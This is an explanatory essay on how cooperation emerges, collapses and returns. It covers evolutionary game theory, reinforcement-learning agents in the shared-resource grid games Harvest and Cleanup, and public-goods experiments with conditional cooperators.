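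Under the replicator equation, if a large population starts with a single reciprocator, reciprocators never grow to 5.6 per cent of it. In a small population they might do so by luck. In a population of 100, for example, reciprocators earn more than selfish agents once there are seven of them, and their number can rise from one to seven by chance.

Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, studied when a single newcomer can take over a population by luck. A newcomer that earns the same as everyone else takes over a population of N with probability 1/N, so selection favours a newcomer whose probability is higher than that. They proved that when selection is weak and the population large, one reciprocator has a better than 1/N chance of replacing selfish agents if its invasion threshold is below one third.

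The one-third figure comes from the path a newcomer's descendants take. Most such families die out early, so low shares count for more than high ones. The weight falls linearly as the share rises, and the weighted average share is one third. Selection therefore favours the newcomer if it would earn more than the residents at a share of one third. In the example, reciprocators at that share earn 6 and selfish agents earn 1, so reciprocators pass easily, with a threshold of 5.6 per cent. They would also pass with three rounds, but not with two.

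The rule fails in very small populations and, unless selection is weak enough, in very large ones. In a very small population, a player who helps a partner helps a large share of its competitors. Nowak and colleagues use payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. With these payoffs, selection favours tit-for-tat only if the game lasts more than 10.5 rounds on average in a population of three, or more than 6.75 in a population of four. In a large population the threshold falls to three rounds, but only if selection is weak enough. Otherwise early losses eliminate nearly every newcomer. For a given strength of selection, cooperation therefore starts most easily in populations of intermediate size.

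In a large population, a steady supply of new reciprocators can take the place of chance. With the payoffs above, the replicator equation puts reciprocators at a disadvantage, but new arrivals can overcome it if they replace more than about 1.4 per cent of the population per time unit. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) reports the related finding that random changes of strategy can raise cooperation in repeated games.

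### Round the cycle

Once reciprocators have displaced the selfish agents, an altruist who joins them earns 20 from every partner, the same as a reciprocator does. Selection then favors neither type, and altruists can become common by drift. The group's return stays at 2 per player per round, as it did while selfish agents drifted in the stag hunt.

Altruists make the population easier to exploit. A selfish newcomer earns 30 from an altruist and 3 from a reciprocator, while everyone else earns 20. Selfish newcomers therefore spread once altruists exceed 17/27, or about 63 per cent, of the population.

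What happens next depends on how many reciprocators are left. If z is the selfish share, the replicator equation for the three types simplifies so that a reciprocator's payoff exceeds the population average by

z(18y − 1)

Whenever selfish agents are present, reciprocators gain ground if their share is above 1/18 (5.6 per cent) and lose it if their share is below, however many altruists there are. They therefore need the same share to invade a selfish population as to rescue a population of altruists.

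| Reciprocators when a few selfish agents arrive | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Above 37% | Selfish agents cannot spread |
| 5.6% to 37% | Selfish agents spread at first, then die out |
| Below 5.6% | Selfish agents take over |

If a population starts with 20 per cent reciprocators and 80 per cent altruists, selfish agents climb to about 30 per cent. By then, the altruists they exploit have become scarcer and reciprocators more common. The selfish agents then disappear, leaving 69 per cent reciprocators and 31 per cent altruists. The average payoff falls from 2 a round to about 1.2 and then returns to 2. If the population starts with 4 per cent reciprocators instead, the early stages look similar, but everyone ends up selfish. Observers therefore cannot tell from the selfish share alone whether a collapse is temporary.

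*A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover* models a lattice where each site adopts the strategy of its highest-scoring neighbour. When nobody makes mistakes, defectors spread very briefly, and then tit-for-tat predominates.

In a finite population, the share of reciprocators eventually falls below the threshold by chance, and chance can later bring it back above. *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) studies this process with the same three strategies. Always defecting is the only strict Nash equilibrium, because an altruist among reciprocators does as well as they do. Even so, the population cycles from defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation and back to defection, and it can spend nearly all of its time at tit-for-tat.

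We can estimate how long cooperation lasts from the payoffs above. Suppose new types arrive so rarely that each one takes over or dies out before the next appears. Selfish agents persist until a reciprocator takes over, and reciprocators persist until an altruist takes over, which each arriving altruist does with probability 1/N. Altruists then soon give way to selfish agents or, less often, to reciprocators. The ratio of time spent with reciprocators to time spent with selfish agents is therefore roughly N times the reciprocator's chance of taking over, the quantity in the one-third rule.

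The next table gives the results for a population of 100. Each player compares itself with another player chosen at random and copies that player with probability 1/(1 + exp(−σ × gap)), where the gap is how much more the other player earns per ten-round game and σ is the strength of selection.

| σ | Chance that one reciprocator takes over | Share of time spent cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 67% |
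| 0.01 | 2.7% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 4.7% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 35% |

Without selection, the population cooperates two thirds of the time because two of the three types cooperate. Moderate selection raises this fraction, but strong selection lowers it because the first few reciprocators nearly always die out, so the population stays selfish for very long periods.

### What mistakes do to the cycle

Mistakes speed up the population's shift from reciprocators to altruists. If one of two reciprocators defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they then take turns defecting until another mistake interrupts them. With a 1 per cent chance of error on each move, a reciprocator earns 19.0 over ten rounds against another reciprocator, while an altruist earns 19.5 because it does not retaliate. In very long games, even rare mistakes halve what two reciprocators earn.

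Selection, not just drift, now helps altruists spread among reciprocators. This advantage disappears when reciprocators fall to about 13 per cent, because altruists do slightly worse than reciprocators against partners that sometimes defect by accident. That is still far too few reciprocators to keep selfish agents out, so errors make outbreaks regular. In a small population, 13 per cent is also close enough to the 5.6 per cent threshold for chance to push reciprocators below it.

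*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* describes the same sequence with errors included. In a population of 100 defectors, a single tit-for-tat player took over with probability 0.013, just above the 0.01 expected for a neutral strategy. Altruists could then easily invade. Defectors could undermine the altruists, as could anti-tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates only after its partner has defected.

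A reciprocator can avoid accidental feuds by sometimes forgiving a defection, but it must not forgive too often. In a long game, defecting once raises a selfish partner's payoff by 1 and lowers it by 3 if the reciprocator retaliates, so retaliation deters defection only if its probability is above one third. The reciprocator can therefore forgive up to two thirds of defections. In *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations with many strategies that differed in how likely they were to cooperate after a partner cooperated or defected. Defectors did best at first, then strict tit-for-tat displaced them, and a more generous version finally replaced tit-for-tat. The generous version needed strict reciprocators to displace the defectors first, a point also made in an account of the work in the magazine Discover.

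Learners can go through the same stages without any births or deaths. In Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, agents started from a random mixture of reactive strategies and learned by reinforcement which one to use. They moved from always defecting to tit-for-tat and then to generous tit-for-tat. They then cycled among generous tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and anti-tit-for-tat, but cooperation stayed close to 100 per cent, so altruism did not lead back to general defection.

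Geng and colleagues also analysed learners that choose each move after seeing the previous round. Tit-for-tat is not stable for such learners, because the best reply to it is to always cooperate, provided they value the future enough. A learner therefore shifts towards altruism deliberately, in its own interest, whereas fixed types shift by drift. "Win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round, can be stable, but only if the weight a learner puts on the next round relative to the current one exceeds c/(b − c), which is 0.5 when b = 3 and c = 1.

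Uncertainty about the opponent can also prevent cooperation from starting. *Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies* (2010) let strategies evolve in environments that differed in how well a player could predict its opponent. Cooperation evolved where opponents were predictable enough, and defection evolved otherwise.

### When the payoffs change as well

The cycle assumes that the benefit and cost of cooperating stay fixed. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, let them evolve along with the strategies. Their populations of 100 players began with a benefit B of 3 and a cost C of 1, and played an endlessly repeated donation game using memory-one strategies. Mutations could raise or lower the benefit a player received, but a larger benefit came with a larger cost. In the main example,

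B = 1.25C + 1.75

Cooperation soon became common and stayed common when only strategies evolved, but it collapsed when payoffs evolved too. Average earnings often fell as well, even though two cooperators could earn more than before.

Players in a cooperative population benefit from a higher B − C, so mutations that raise both B and C spread. At C = 10, for example, B is 14.25 and mutual cooperation yields 4.25 a round instead of 2. But cooperation's resistance to defectors depends on the ratio of B to C, which has dropped from 3 to about 1.4, so each mutation that benefits its bearer also makes the population slightly easier to invade.

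Stewart and Plotkin derived exactly which strategies can resist invasion by any other. In this example, their formulas imply that 71 per cent of the strategies that cooperate with themselves are resistant at the start, as are 13 per cent of those that defect against themselves. At C = 10 the figures are 18 and 32 per cent. With ten rounds, the tit-for-tat threshold rises from 5.6 to 26 per cent over the same increase in C. It passes one third when C exceeds 21, beyond which weak selection no longer helps a lone reciprocator in a large population. Cooperation therefore becomes harder to restore as C rises, even though the reward for restoring it grows.

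Whether cooperation collapses depends on the trade-off between its benefit and its cost. If mutations raise the benefit without changing the cost, cooperation lasts. If costs rise faster than benefits, players evolve towards smaller stakes and more cooperation, although each act of cooperation then yields less.

Stewart and Plotkin found one way cooperation can return after it collapses. They added mutations that let a player who cooperates with a defector recover part of the lost benefit. The remaining cooperators gained from these mutations, which turned the game from a prisoner's dilemma into a snowdrift game, and the population settled into taking turns at cooperating. Cooperation returned because the game had changed, not because reciprocators had crossed a threshold.

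### Altruists who return by being popular

In the cycle, altruists undermine the reciprocators who allowed them to spread, but they may instead help sustain cooperation if agents can choose their partners. In *Emergence of cooperation, selection of interactions and network formation*, Chavalarias studied a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other replies. Each agent moves first once per period and keeps an address book of partners who cooperated with it when it moved first. It sometimes picks a partner from the book and otherwise meets someone at random.

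Two of his theorems concern populations with only two types. A few altruists cannot invade a very large population of selfish agents, but a few reciprocators can become more common by drift. While reciprocators are rare, they expect strangers to defect, so they also defect when they move first. They therefore behave exactly like selfish agents and earn the same.

Once there are enough reciprocators, altruists can return. A reciprocator that happens to defect against an altruist gets a cooperative reply, remembers the altruist, and returns to cooperate. A few altruists therefore attract many visits from reciprocators. One simulation of 1,000 agents began with 80 per cent selfish agents, 19 per cent reciprocators and 1 per cent altruists. The population moved to a mixture of all three types and circled around it for 25,000 periods, about 250 average lifetimes.

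With the settings of that simulation, Chavalarias's payoff formulas imply that a few altruists earn more than selfish agents once reciprocators exceed about 1.6 per cent. If partners always met at random, the share of reciprocators would have to be at least one third, the point at which they start to cooperate with strangers. The low threshold therefore depends mostly on partner choice, which requires agents to recognise and find one another again.

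The payoffs help too, because a cooperator who meets a defector earns 0 in this game, so visits from selfish agents do an altruist no harm. In the donation game, an altruist would lose 1 on each such visit, and its popularity would attract exploiters as well as cooperators. Chavalarias expected cooperation to survive occasional mistakes in carrying out a move, but did not test this.

### Reputation as a route back

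Reciprocators with short memories or changing partners can still act on what others know. Geng and colleagues work out how reliable that knowledge must be. In their model a player acquires a good reputation by cooperating and a bad one by defecting, and a partner sees this reputation with probability q. Learners keep cooperating with well-regarded players only if

γq > c/b

where γ is the weight they put on the next round. With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, partners must know a player's reputation at least 37 per cent of the time.

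This simple scoring has a weakness that resembles the feuds between reciprocators, because a player who refuses to help a defector gets a bad reputation, as if it had cheated a cooperator. Such a refusal is justified under norms that also take account of the recipient's reputation. Geng and colleagues found that eight of these norms can sustain cooperation among learners if reputations are almost always visible and γ exceeds c/b. In their simulations, agents that began by always defecting reached cooperation under all eight.

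Reputation can also create a new way for cooperation to fail. *The rise and fall of cooperation through reputation and group polarization* describes simulated populations in which most agents are "friend-focused" and a minority are "Heider agents", named after the psychologist Fritz Heider. The Heider agents gradually spread and split the population into hostile camps, and defectors can then invade. As in the cycle above, the type that makes this invasion possible spreads while cooperation is high.

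In *Emergence of cooperation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a more abrupt collapse when reputation affects how much agents learn from their neighbours' payoffs. They placed 10,000 learners on a square grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 and mutual defection gave 0. When one player defected against a cooperator, the defector earned 1 + t and the cooperator lost t, so t measures the temptation to defect. An agent whose neighbours had low reputations learned from its own payoff. The higher their reputations, the more weight it shifted to their average payoff, which made it prosocial towards reputable neighbours and selfish towards others.

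Defecting always raises an agent's own average payoff by t, whereas cooperating raises its neighbours' average by (1 + t)/4. If r is the neighbours' average reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, an agent learns to cooperate when r(1 + t)/4 exceeds (1 − r)t, which means

r > 4t / (1 + 5t)

If cooperators have a reputation of 1 and defectors 0, an agent with four neighbours has a reason to cooperate if two of them cooperate and t is below one third. Above that, three must cooperate. One is enough only if t is below about 0.09, and an agent surrounded by defectors never has a reason to cooperate.

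In the simulations, the whole population ended up cooperating when the temptation t was 0.42 or less, and switched abruptly to full defection as t increased further. At t = 0.47, runs with the same settings ended with either about 80 per cent cooperation or none. The outcome depended on whether a cluster of cooperators survived the early stages and grew large enough to spread. Just below the critical temptation, cooperation fell almost to zero and then recovered after about 100,000 steps. In runs that ended in defection, agents had learned to defect whatever their neighbours did, so an occasional cooperator did not change their behaviour.

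All the agents in this model follow the same learning rule, so cooperation collapses through changes in their behaviour rather than in the share of each type. The experiment varied the temptation to defect, not the number of selfish agents, so it does not give a critical selfish share. It does show a collapse point with two possible outcomes on the same side of it. The result also depended on agents learning slowly and caring about the future, since those that updated their estimates quickly ended up defecting.

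A single learner may be able to restart cooperation if the others respond to its reputation. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put one learner among nine agents that defected unless their partner's reputation was above 0.5. Reputations started at 0 and ranged from −1 to 1. Each act of cooperation raised a player's reputation with its partner by 0.25, so without gossip, a player had to cooperate three times before that partner would cooperate with it. The learner, which was trained only on its own reward, learned that it earned more reward by continuing to cooperate. The others then cooperated with it, which improved their own reputations, so they began to cooperate with one another too. Gossip spread the effect fastest when the learner was well connected in the network.

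The nine agents were more like reciprocators that had not yet had a reason to cooperate than like the selfish agents of the cycle, which reputation would not influence. Song and colleagues also kept the group's membership fixed, so the experiment does not show whether the learner's type would spread. In a mixed group, the learner cooperated slightly less with agents that cooperated unconditionally, since it could exploit them with little damage to its reputation.

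When every agent in the group used this learning method, cooperation emerged from scratch, but it depended on both gossip and direct experience. Cooperation dropped noticeably when agents had no gossip and knew only the partners they had met. It did not emerge at all without direct experience, because agents were passing on opinions that none of them had checked against anyone's behaviour.

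## Shared-resource games with deep reinforcement learners: payoff curves and what they predict

In the repeated games above, an agent cooperates by picking one of two moves. People who share a fishery cooperate through more complex behaviour, such as leaving a depleted spot alone or giving up a day's fishing to repair the harbour. A learner in that setting has to discover both what helps and how to do it. Researchers study this problem in small video games on a grid, where each agent trains a neural network on what it sees and earns. The two standard games are Harvest, where agents can ruin a common resource by taking too much, and Cleanup, where they can ruin it by contributing too little.

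### The two games

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained agents on an early form of Harvest. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used a similar version alongside Cleanup, with five agents in each game. (Their Harvest is not the two-player game of the same name in Peysakhovich and Lerer's study.)

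In Harvest, an agent earns 1 for each apple it picks, and apples regrow only near other apples. In Hughes and colleagues' version, an empty spot with three or more apples nearby regrows its apple with probability 0.05 per step. Regrowth therefore takes 20 steps on average, compared with 50 when two apples are nearby and 200 when there is one. With none nearby, the spot stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch therefore earns 1 but prevents the patch from regrowing for the rest of the episode.

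In Cleanup, apples grow in a field supplied by a separate body of water, where waste builds up. Apples grow more slowly as waste increases, and beyond a certain level none grow. Each episode starts just past that level, so nobody earns anything until someone leaves the field to clean. Players earn nothing for cleaning, and the apples it produces go to whoever is in the field.

Agents in both games can also fire a beam at one another. In Hughes and colleagues' version, a hit reduces the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. In Perolat and colleagues' version, a hit removes the target from the game for 25 steps without directly changing either agent's reward.

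### Fear and greed with many players

Hughes and colleagues define a sequential social dilemma as a game with two separate sets of policies, one for cooperation and one for defection. A policy is a rule that turns an agent's observations into actions. Let R_c(n) be the average payoff of the cooperating policies when n of the N players cooperate, and R_d(n) the average payoff of the defecting policies. If k of the other players cooperate, a player earns R_c(k + 1) by cooperating and R_d(k) by defecting. Plotting both against k gives the payoff curves. The game is a sequential social dilemma if it meets the following N-player versions of the three conditions given earlier for two players.

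1. R_c(N) > R_d(0).
2. R_c(N) > R_c(1). (The paper writes R_c(0) here, counting only the companions.)
3. R_d(k) > R_c(k + 1) when few companions cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both.

A dilemma is intertemporal if defecting is also the best choice over any short enough period. Both games are intertemporal because picking an apple gives an immediate reward, while the damage comes later.

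As in the two-player games, selfish agents can invade if there is greed, and cooperators cannot return if there is fear. By definition, greed and fear depend on the chosen policies as well as the rules of the game, so the same game can have fear with one pair of policies and greed with another.

### From a payoff table to a population

To predict how each strategy's share of a population will change, one has to average the payoff curves over the groups that players may be in. Tuyls and colleagues start from a table with one row for each possible composition of a group. Two strategies and five players need six rows. Three strategies and six players need 28, compared with 729 if it mattered which player used which strategy. One then averages each strategy's payoff over groups drawn at random from a large population, updates the shares with the replicator equation, and repeats the process until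 the shares stop changing.

The following numbers are invented. Five players meet, and each earns an amount that depends on how many of the other four cooperate.

| Cooperating companions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings of a cooperator | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Earnings of a defector | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 |

This game has greed but no fear. A lone defector among cooperators earns 8.5 instead of 6, and a lone cooperator among defectors earns 2 instead of 0.5. If cooperators make up a share x of the population, a player has 4x cooperating companions on average, and because earnings rise by a fixed step in each row,

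payoff of a cooperator = 2 + 4x

payoff of a defector = 0.5 + 8x

When 90 per cent of the population cooperates, defectors earn 7.7 and cooperators 5.6, so defectors spread. When 10 per cent cooperate, cooperators earn 2.4 and defectors 1.3, so cooperators spread. The population settles at 37.5 per cent cooperators, where both earn 3.5. A few defectors who enter a fully cooperative population therefore reduce its average return from 6 to 3.5. The average would be 0.5 if everyone defected. If x is the fraction who cooperate, the average return is 0.5 + 9.5x − 4x², which falls smoothly as x falls, with no point at which it collapses.

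Swapping the two rows reverses the sign of the payoff difference at every point. Cooperators now earn from 0.5 to 8.5 and defectors from 2 to 6, so the game has fear but no greed. The payoffs are still equal at 37.5 per cent cooperation, but that share is now a tipping point. If more than 37.5 per cent cooperate, cooperators take over and everyone earns 8.5. If fewer do, defectors take over and everyone earns 2. The selection threshold is therefore a selfish share of 62.5 per cent.

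A strategy's expected payoff is the average that a single player using it earns against four random companions, as Wellman and colleagues define it. The formula that Tuyls and colleagues print instead averages the strategy's payoff over all groups that contain it, so a group with one cooperator counts as much as a group with four. This is wrong because selection acts on players, and the second group has four times as many cooperators. For the first table, the printed formula would put the balance near 20 per cent.

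The prediction also requires a population much larger than one group. Suppose the five players are the whole population and two of them cooperate. The cooperators earn 3 and the defectors 4.5. Neither kind would gain by switching, since a cooperator who defected would earn 2.5 and a defector who cooperated would earn 4. But if players copy whoever earns more, the cooperators will start defecting, because defectors earn more at every mix within a single group, and the return will fall to 0.5. In a population of 30 that forms random groups of five, the balance is at about 10 cooperators, or 33 per cent. This matters because many of the experiments below train only one group.

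### How researchers measured the curves

These payoffs come from simulation, like the meta-game entries earlier, but researchers first have to train the policies. The three studies below produced their two sets of policies in different ways.

Perolat and colleagues compared agents whose policies used the time-out beam, which they called taggers, with agents whose policies did not. After 3,000 episodes of training, taggers earned more than non-taggers at every mix of the two. Selection on these payoffs would leave only taggers, even though the group's return was highest with seven non-taggers. After 500 episodes, each player who switched from tagging to not tagging lowered the returns of all the others. Later in training, once there were more than five non-taggers, each additional one raised the taggers' returns and lowered those of the other non-taggers.

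Taggers are not quite the same as defectors, though. When Perolat and colleagues let only one of twelve agents use the beam, it drove the others out of one part of the map and harvested there sustainably. It earned more than the other eleven, which mostly stripped the rest of the map.

All of these agents were selfish learners, so their returns collapsed without any change in the mix of types. When every agent could tag, the group earned a high return at the start of training, because agents that move at random leave plenty of apples. After about 900 episodes they harvested so well that they stripped the map halfway through each episode, and they collected less than half as many apples as they had at random. From about episode 1,500 they learned to tag one another. Tagged agents cannot harvest, so the stock recovered, and returns eventually rose slightly above their starting level. When the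 experimenters disabled the tagging beam, agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended.

Hughes and colleagues produced their policies by changing the games. In Harvest, they made some agents cooperate by preventing them from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they made some agents defect by removing their ability to clean, and gave the others a small share of the group's reward to encourage cleaning. Both games then met the three conditions. The rules of Cleanup alone determine one end of its curves. A defector among defectors earns nothing, so a lone cleaner cannot do worse, apart from fines.

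Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, changed the rewards instead. They trained some groups on a common reward to produce cooperators, and others with each agent on its own reward to produce defectors. They then mixed the two kinds without further training and averaged their rewards over 30 episodes. Their suite includes three versions of Harvest and one of Cleanup, each with seven agents.

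All three versions of Harvest showed fear but no greed. An agent did better by cooperating if all its companions cooperated, and by defecting if some of them defected. With these policies, Harvest has a tipping point, and a few selfish agents could not spread among cooperators.

The tipping point may still be close to the cooperative end. In the open version, a single defector severely reduced everyone else's returns by taking the last apple in each patch. As a rough model, suppose that a cooperator earns 1 if all six companions cooperate and nothing otherwise, and that a defector always earns 0.5. The two earn the same when (1 − s)⁶ = 0.5, so the selection threshold is a selfish share s of about 11 per cent. Selection favours cooperators below that share, but the group's average return still falls from 1 to 0.5 as the selfish share rises from zero to the threshold. In the game, a defector's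 return also falls as other defectors join it, which would raise the threshold somewhat.

In the closed version of Harvest, the apples lie in two rooms, and it takes more than one defector to do severe damage because a lone defector that strips one room must then find the entrance to the other. In the rough model, the threshold rises to about 26 per cent if cooperators can withstand one defecting companion.

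Guo and colleagues' measurements showed greed in Cleanup, meaning that beyond some number of cleaners an agent earned more by staying in the field. Apples grew only if at least three agents cleaned, so an agent with fewer than two cleaning companions earns nothing, and one with exactly two earns something only by cleaning. These curves predict coexistence, but cooperators would recover very slowly from small numbers. If they make up 1 per cent of a large population, a cooperator finds exactly two others among its six companions in about one group in 700, and in nearly all other groups it earns what a defector earns. If cleaning reduced an agent's payoff even slightly, rare cooperators would earn less than defectors, which would create a threshold, as in the dam example.

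### How much an agent has to care

Guo and colleagues also varied how prosocial the agents were, by the same amount for every agent in a group. The weight in the table is how much an agent values a reward to one companion relative to the same reward to itself. Agents with a weight of 0 are selfish, and agents with a weight of 1 receive the common reward. The entries are average returns.

| Weight on a companion's reward | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
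|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, open version | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |

In the open version of Harvest, agents with a weight of 0.25 did almost as badly as selfish ones, so replacing one type with the other would hardly change the group's return. In Cleanup, the same weight raised the return from zero to 1,260, and the best weight was 0.5. With a fully common reward, an agent has trouble telling which of its actions helped, and it can benefit from others' work without contributing.

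### When only some agents dislike inequality

Hughes and colleagues gave agents one of two motives, adapted from Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 model of human fairness. An envious agent loses subjective reward when others earn more than it does, and a guilty agent loses it when it earns more than others. The material payoff is still apples and fines. Players in a grid game receive rewards at different moments, so each agent compares running totals in which older rewards count for less.

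In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents learned to cooperate. Two of them cleaned consistently, and the group earned a large return. Cleaning is the quickest way for a guilty agent to stop being ahead, because it produces apples for others. But guilt worked only if a large proportion of the group had it, and Hughes and colleagues describe guilty agents as "quite exploitable". Envy did not help in Cleanup. An envious agent can fine those who stay in the field, but this does not make cleaning more attractive.

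Harvest gave the opposite result. Making all five agents guilty helped only slightly, but one envious agent in a group of five was enough to make harvesting sustainable. The envious agent fined others that took too much, and they learned to hold back. These fines were wasteful, since each one removes 51 from the group's total. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy signal, its benefit disappeared in both games.

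A simplified model in their appendix helps to explain why guilt needs numbers and envy does not. In the short run, a defector earns d and a cooperator earns the smaller amount c. If a share x of the group cooperates, a defector is ahead of the average by (d − c)x. Let w be the weight of its guilt. The subjective reward for defecting is then

d − w(d − c)x

which is lower than c only if x is above 1/w. With a weight of 2, a guilty learner prefers to cooperate only if more than half of the group already does, so learning has a tipping point.

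Envy works through punishment that falls more heavily on defectors than on cooperators. Let v measure that difference. The model's two payoff lines then differ by

(d − c)[1 − v(1 − x)]

in favour of defecting. With v equal to 2, cooperating is better whenever fewer than half of the group cooperates, so learners move towards a stable mix from below. The same model assumes that some agent has already begun to punish. Hughes and colleagues argue that this can happen if agents first learn to defect, as they do in Harvest, whereas guilt needs several early cooperators, as in Cleanup.

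These lines determine what agents learn, but which type spreads depends on material payoffs. A selfish agent among guilty ones can stay in the field while they clean, so it would probably earn more than they do. An envious agent loses 1 for each fine it imposes while its target loses 50, so it may well come out ahead of its companions, much like the spiteful firms described earlier. Hughes and colleagues report group measures, such as total return and how evenly or sustainably it was earned, so their results do not show whether either agent would earn more than its companions.

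### What fixed policies leave out

A payoff curve compares policies that have stopped learning. Guo and colleagues trained cooperators and defectors in separate groups, so neither had met the other kind before the measurement. In the open version of Harvest, the cooperators kept leaving apples on the trees when a defector was present, and the defector took them. If the cooperators had kept learning, they might have started to pick more apples or use the beam, and either change would have altered the curves.

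The policies may also play badly in the mixed groups. In Coins, a two-player game from the same suite, a player scores 1 for collecting any coin, but the partner loses 2 if the coin is the partner's colour. If the partner takes only its own colour, a selfish player does best by taking every coin it passes. Yet Guo and colleagues list Coins among the games in which an agent does better to cooperate when its companions all cooperate. The most likely explanation is that their defectors, which had trained beside other defectors, were not good at exploiting a cooperator. If so, the absence of greed (an incentive to defect against cooperators) reflects those two networks rather than the game, and a selfish agent trained beside cooperators would be able to invade.

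The two studies also disagree about Harvest. *OpenSocialJax* found that, among language-model agents, defection had a higher payoff than cooperation at every mix of the two, so selfish agents would take over from any starting share. Guo and colleagues' curves imply a tipping point instead. The studies used different agents, group sizes and ways of producing defectors, and it is unclear which of these differences explains the disagreement.

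A game's resemblance to a familiar matrix game can also give a different prediction from its measured payoff curves. Guo and colleagues class Mushrooms, in which some mushrooms feed only the other players, with the snowdrift game. They class Coop Mining, in which two to four players must strike gold together, with the stag hunt. The snowdrift game has greed and the stag hunt has fear, but their measured curves show fear in Mushrooms and mainly greed in Coop Mining. Going by class, Mushrooms would have a stable mix and Coop Mining a tipping point, while the curves predict a tipping point in Mushrooms and a stable mix in Coop Mining.

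Payoff curves made by altering a game to create defectors or cooperators measure what agents earn by cleaning or holding back. This is enough to show that the game is a dilemma, but not what a selfish or prosocial type would earn, because each type might learn either behaviour depending on its companions. The defectors in Hughes and colleagues' version of Cleanup could not clean, whereas a selfish agent can, and would if it expected to eat enough of the resulting apples. Their cooperators in Harvest were ordinary agents that the game stopped from overharvesting. The common-reward agents in Guo and colleagues' Cleanup groups are also a poor stand-in for the prosocial type, because they earned only a little over half as much as agents that weighted their companions' rewards at one half.

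Wellman and colleagues describe adding policies to the payoff table as a partial remedy for having too few. In Harvest, one would train a selfish agent among cooperators, add its policy as a third strategy, and recompute the dynamics. If that agent earns more than the cooperators, the predicted tipping point disappears. One could then add a prosocial agent trained in the mixed group, and so on.

The more direct test, described earlier, is to retrain the agents at each selfish share. A seven-player game has only eight compositions, and speed is now less of an obstacle because SocialJax can run a billion steps of a simple game in under three hours. Few studies have done this for shared-resource games. Hughes and colleagues trained groups in which only some agents were averse to inequality. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues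 (2020) trained populations of 30 with varied degrees of altruism, starting afresh for each mix. But in both studies, the mix of types stayed fixed throughout training.

Even fewer studies let selection act on the rewards themselves. Hughes and colleagues left open whether a dislike of inequality would emerge among evolving reinforcement learners, and mentioned a forthcoming study by Wang and colleagues that would evolve agents' internal rewards. The tipping point in Harvest and the stable mix in Cleanup remain predictions about particular trained networks. Nobody has yet observed a selfish type spread or die out in either game under the conditions that the curves assume.

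## Small groups of people and language models: how many free-riders cooperation survives

Few studies of shared-resource games have retrained their agents for each proportion of selfish agents. Experiments with people and language models come closer to testing each proportion, because their groups have only four to ten members and researchers can count the free-riders. Free-riders contribute little or nothing but still share in what the others produce. Each member keeps its type throughout, so the experiments measure how behaviour responds to a mix of types.

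### Conditional cooperators

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, had 44 people play a public-goods game once, in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens, and every token in the common pot returned 0.4 tokens to each member, so a selfish player would keep all 20. Participants chose a contribution, then filled in a table stating what they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three. The table counted for one randomly chosen member of each group, so any entry could cost its author money.

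About 30 per cent of participants contributed nothing, whatever the others gave. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more, though usually a little less than the others' average. Another 14 per cent raised their contributions as the others gave more, but only up to a point, and then lowered them. If groups of four form at random from such a population, only about one in four has no free-rider.

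A conditional cooperator resembles a reciprocator but responds to the group's average, so it cannot withhold from a free-rider without also withholding from everyone else. Suppose one of five players always gives nothing, and the other four start at 20 tokens and then give the average of what their companions gave in the previous round. Each of the four has three companions who gave 20 and one who gave nothing, so it gives 15 in the second round, 11.25 in the third, and less than 5 by the sixth. With two free-riders, the other three players' contributions halve every round and fall to 0.6 by the sixth, so an observer who saw only that round would mistake all five players for free-riders.

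Contributions can also decline in a group without free-riders. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Goods Experiments*, found that people on average only partly match others' contributions. If everyone gave 90 per cent of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions would fall by 10 per cent each round.

With exact copying, any free-rider eventually brings contributions to zero unless someone keeps giving whatever the others do. If a group has u members who always give 20 and f who give nothing, the copiers settle at

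20 × u / (u + f)

With one steadfast contributor and one free-rider in the group, the copiers settle at 10 tokens, and a second steadfast contributor raises this to 13.3. The number of copiers affects only how quickly they reach these levels, so the few members who ignore the others determine the outcome for the majority, who copy.

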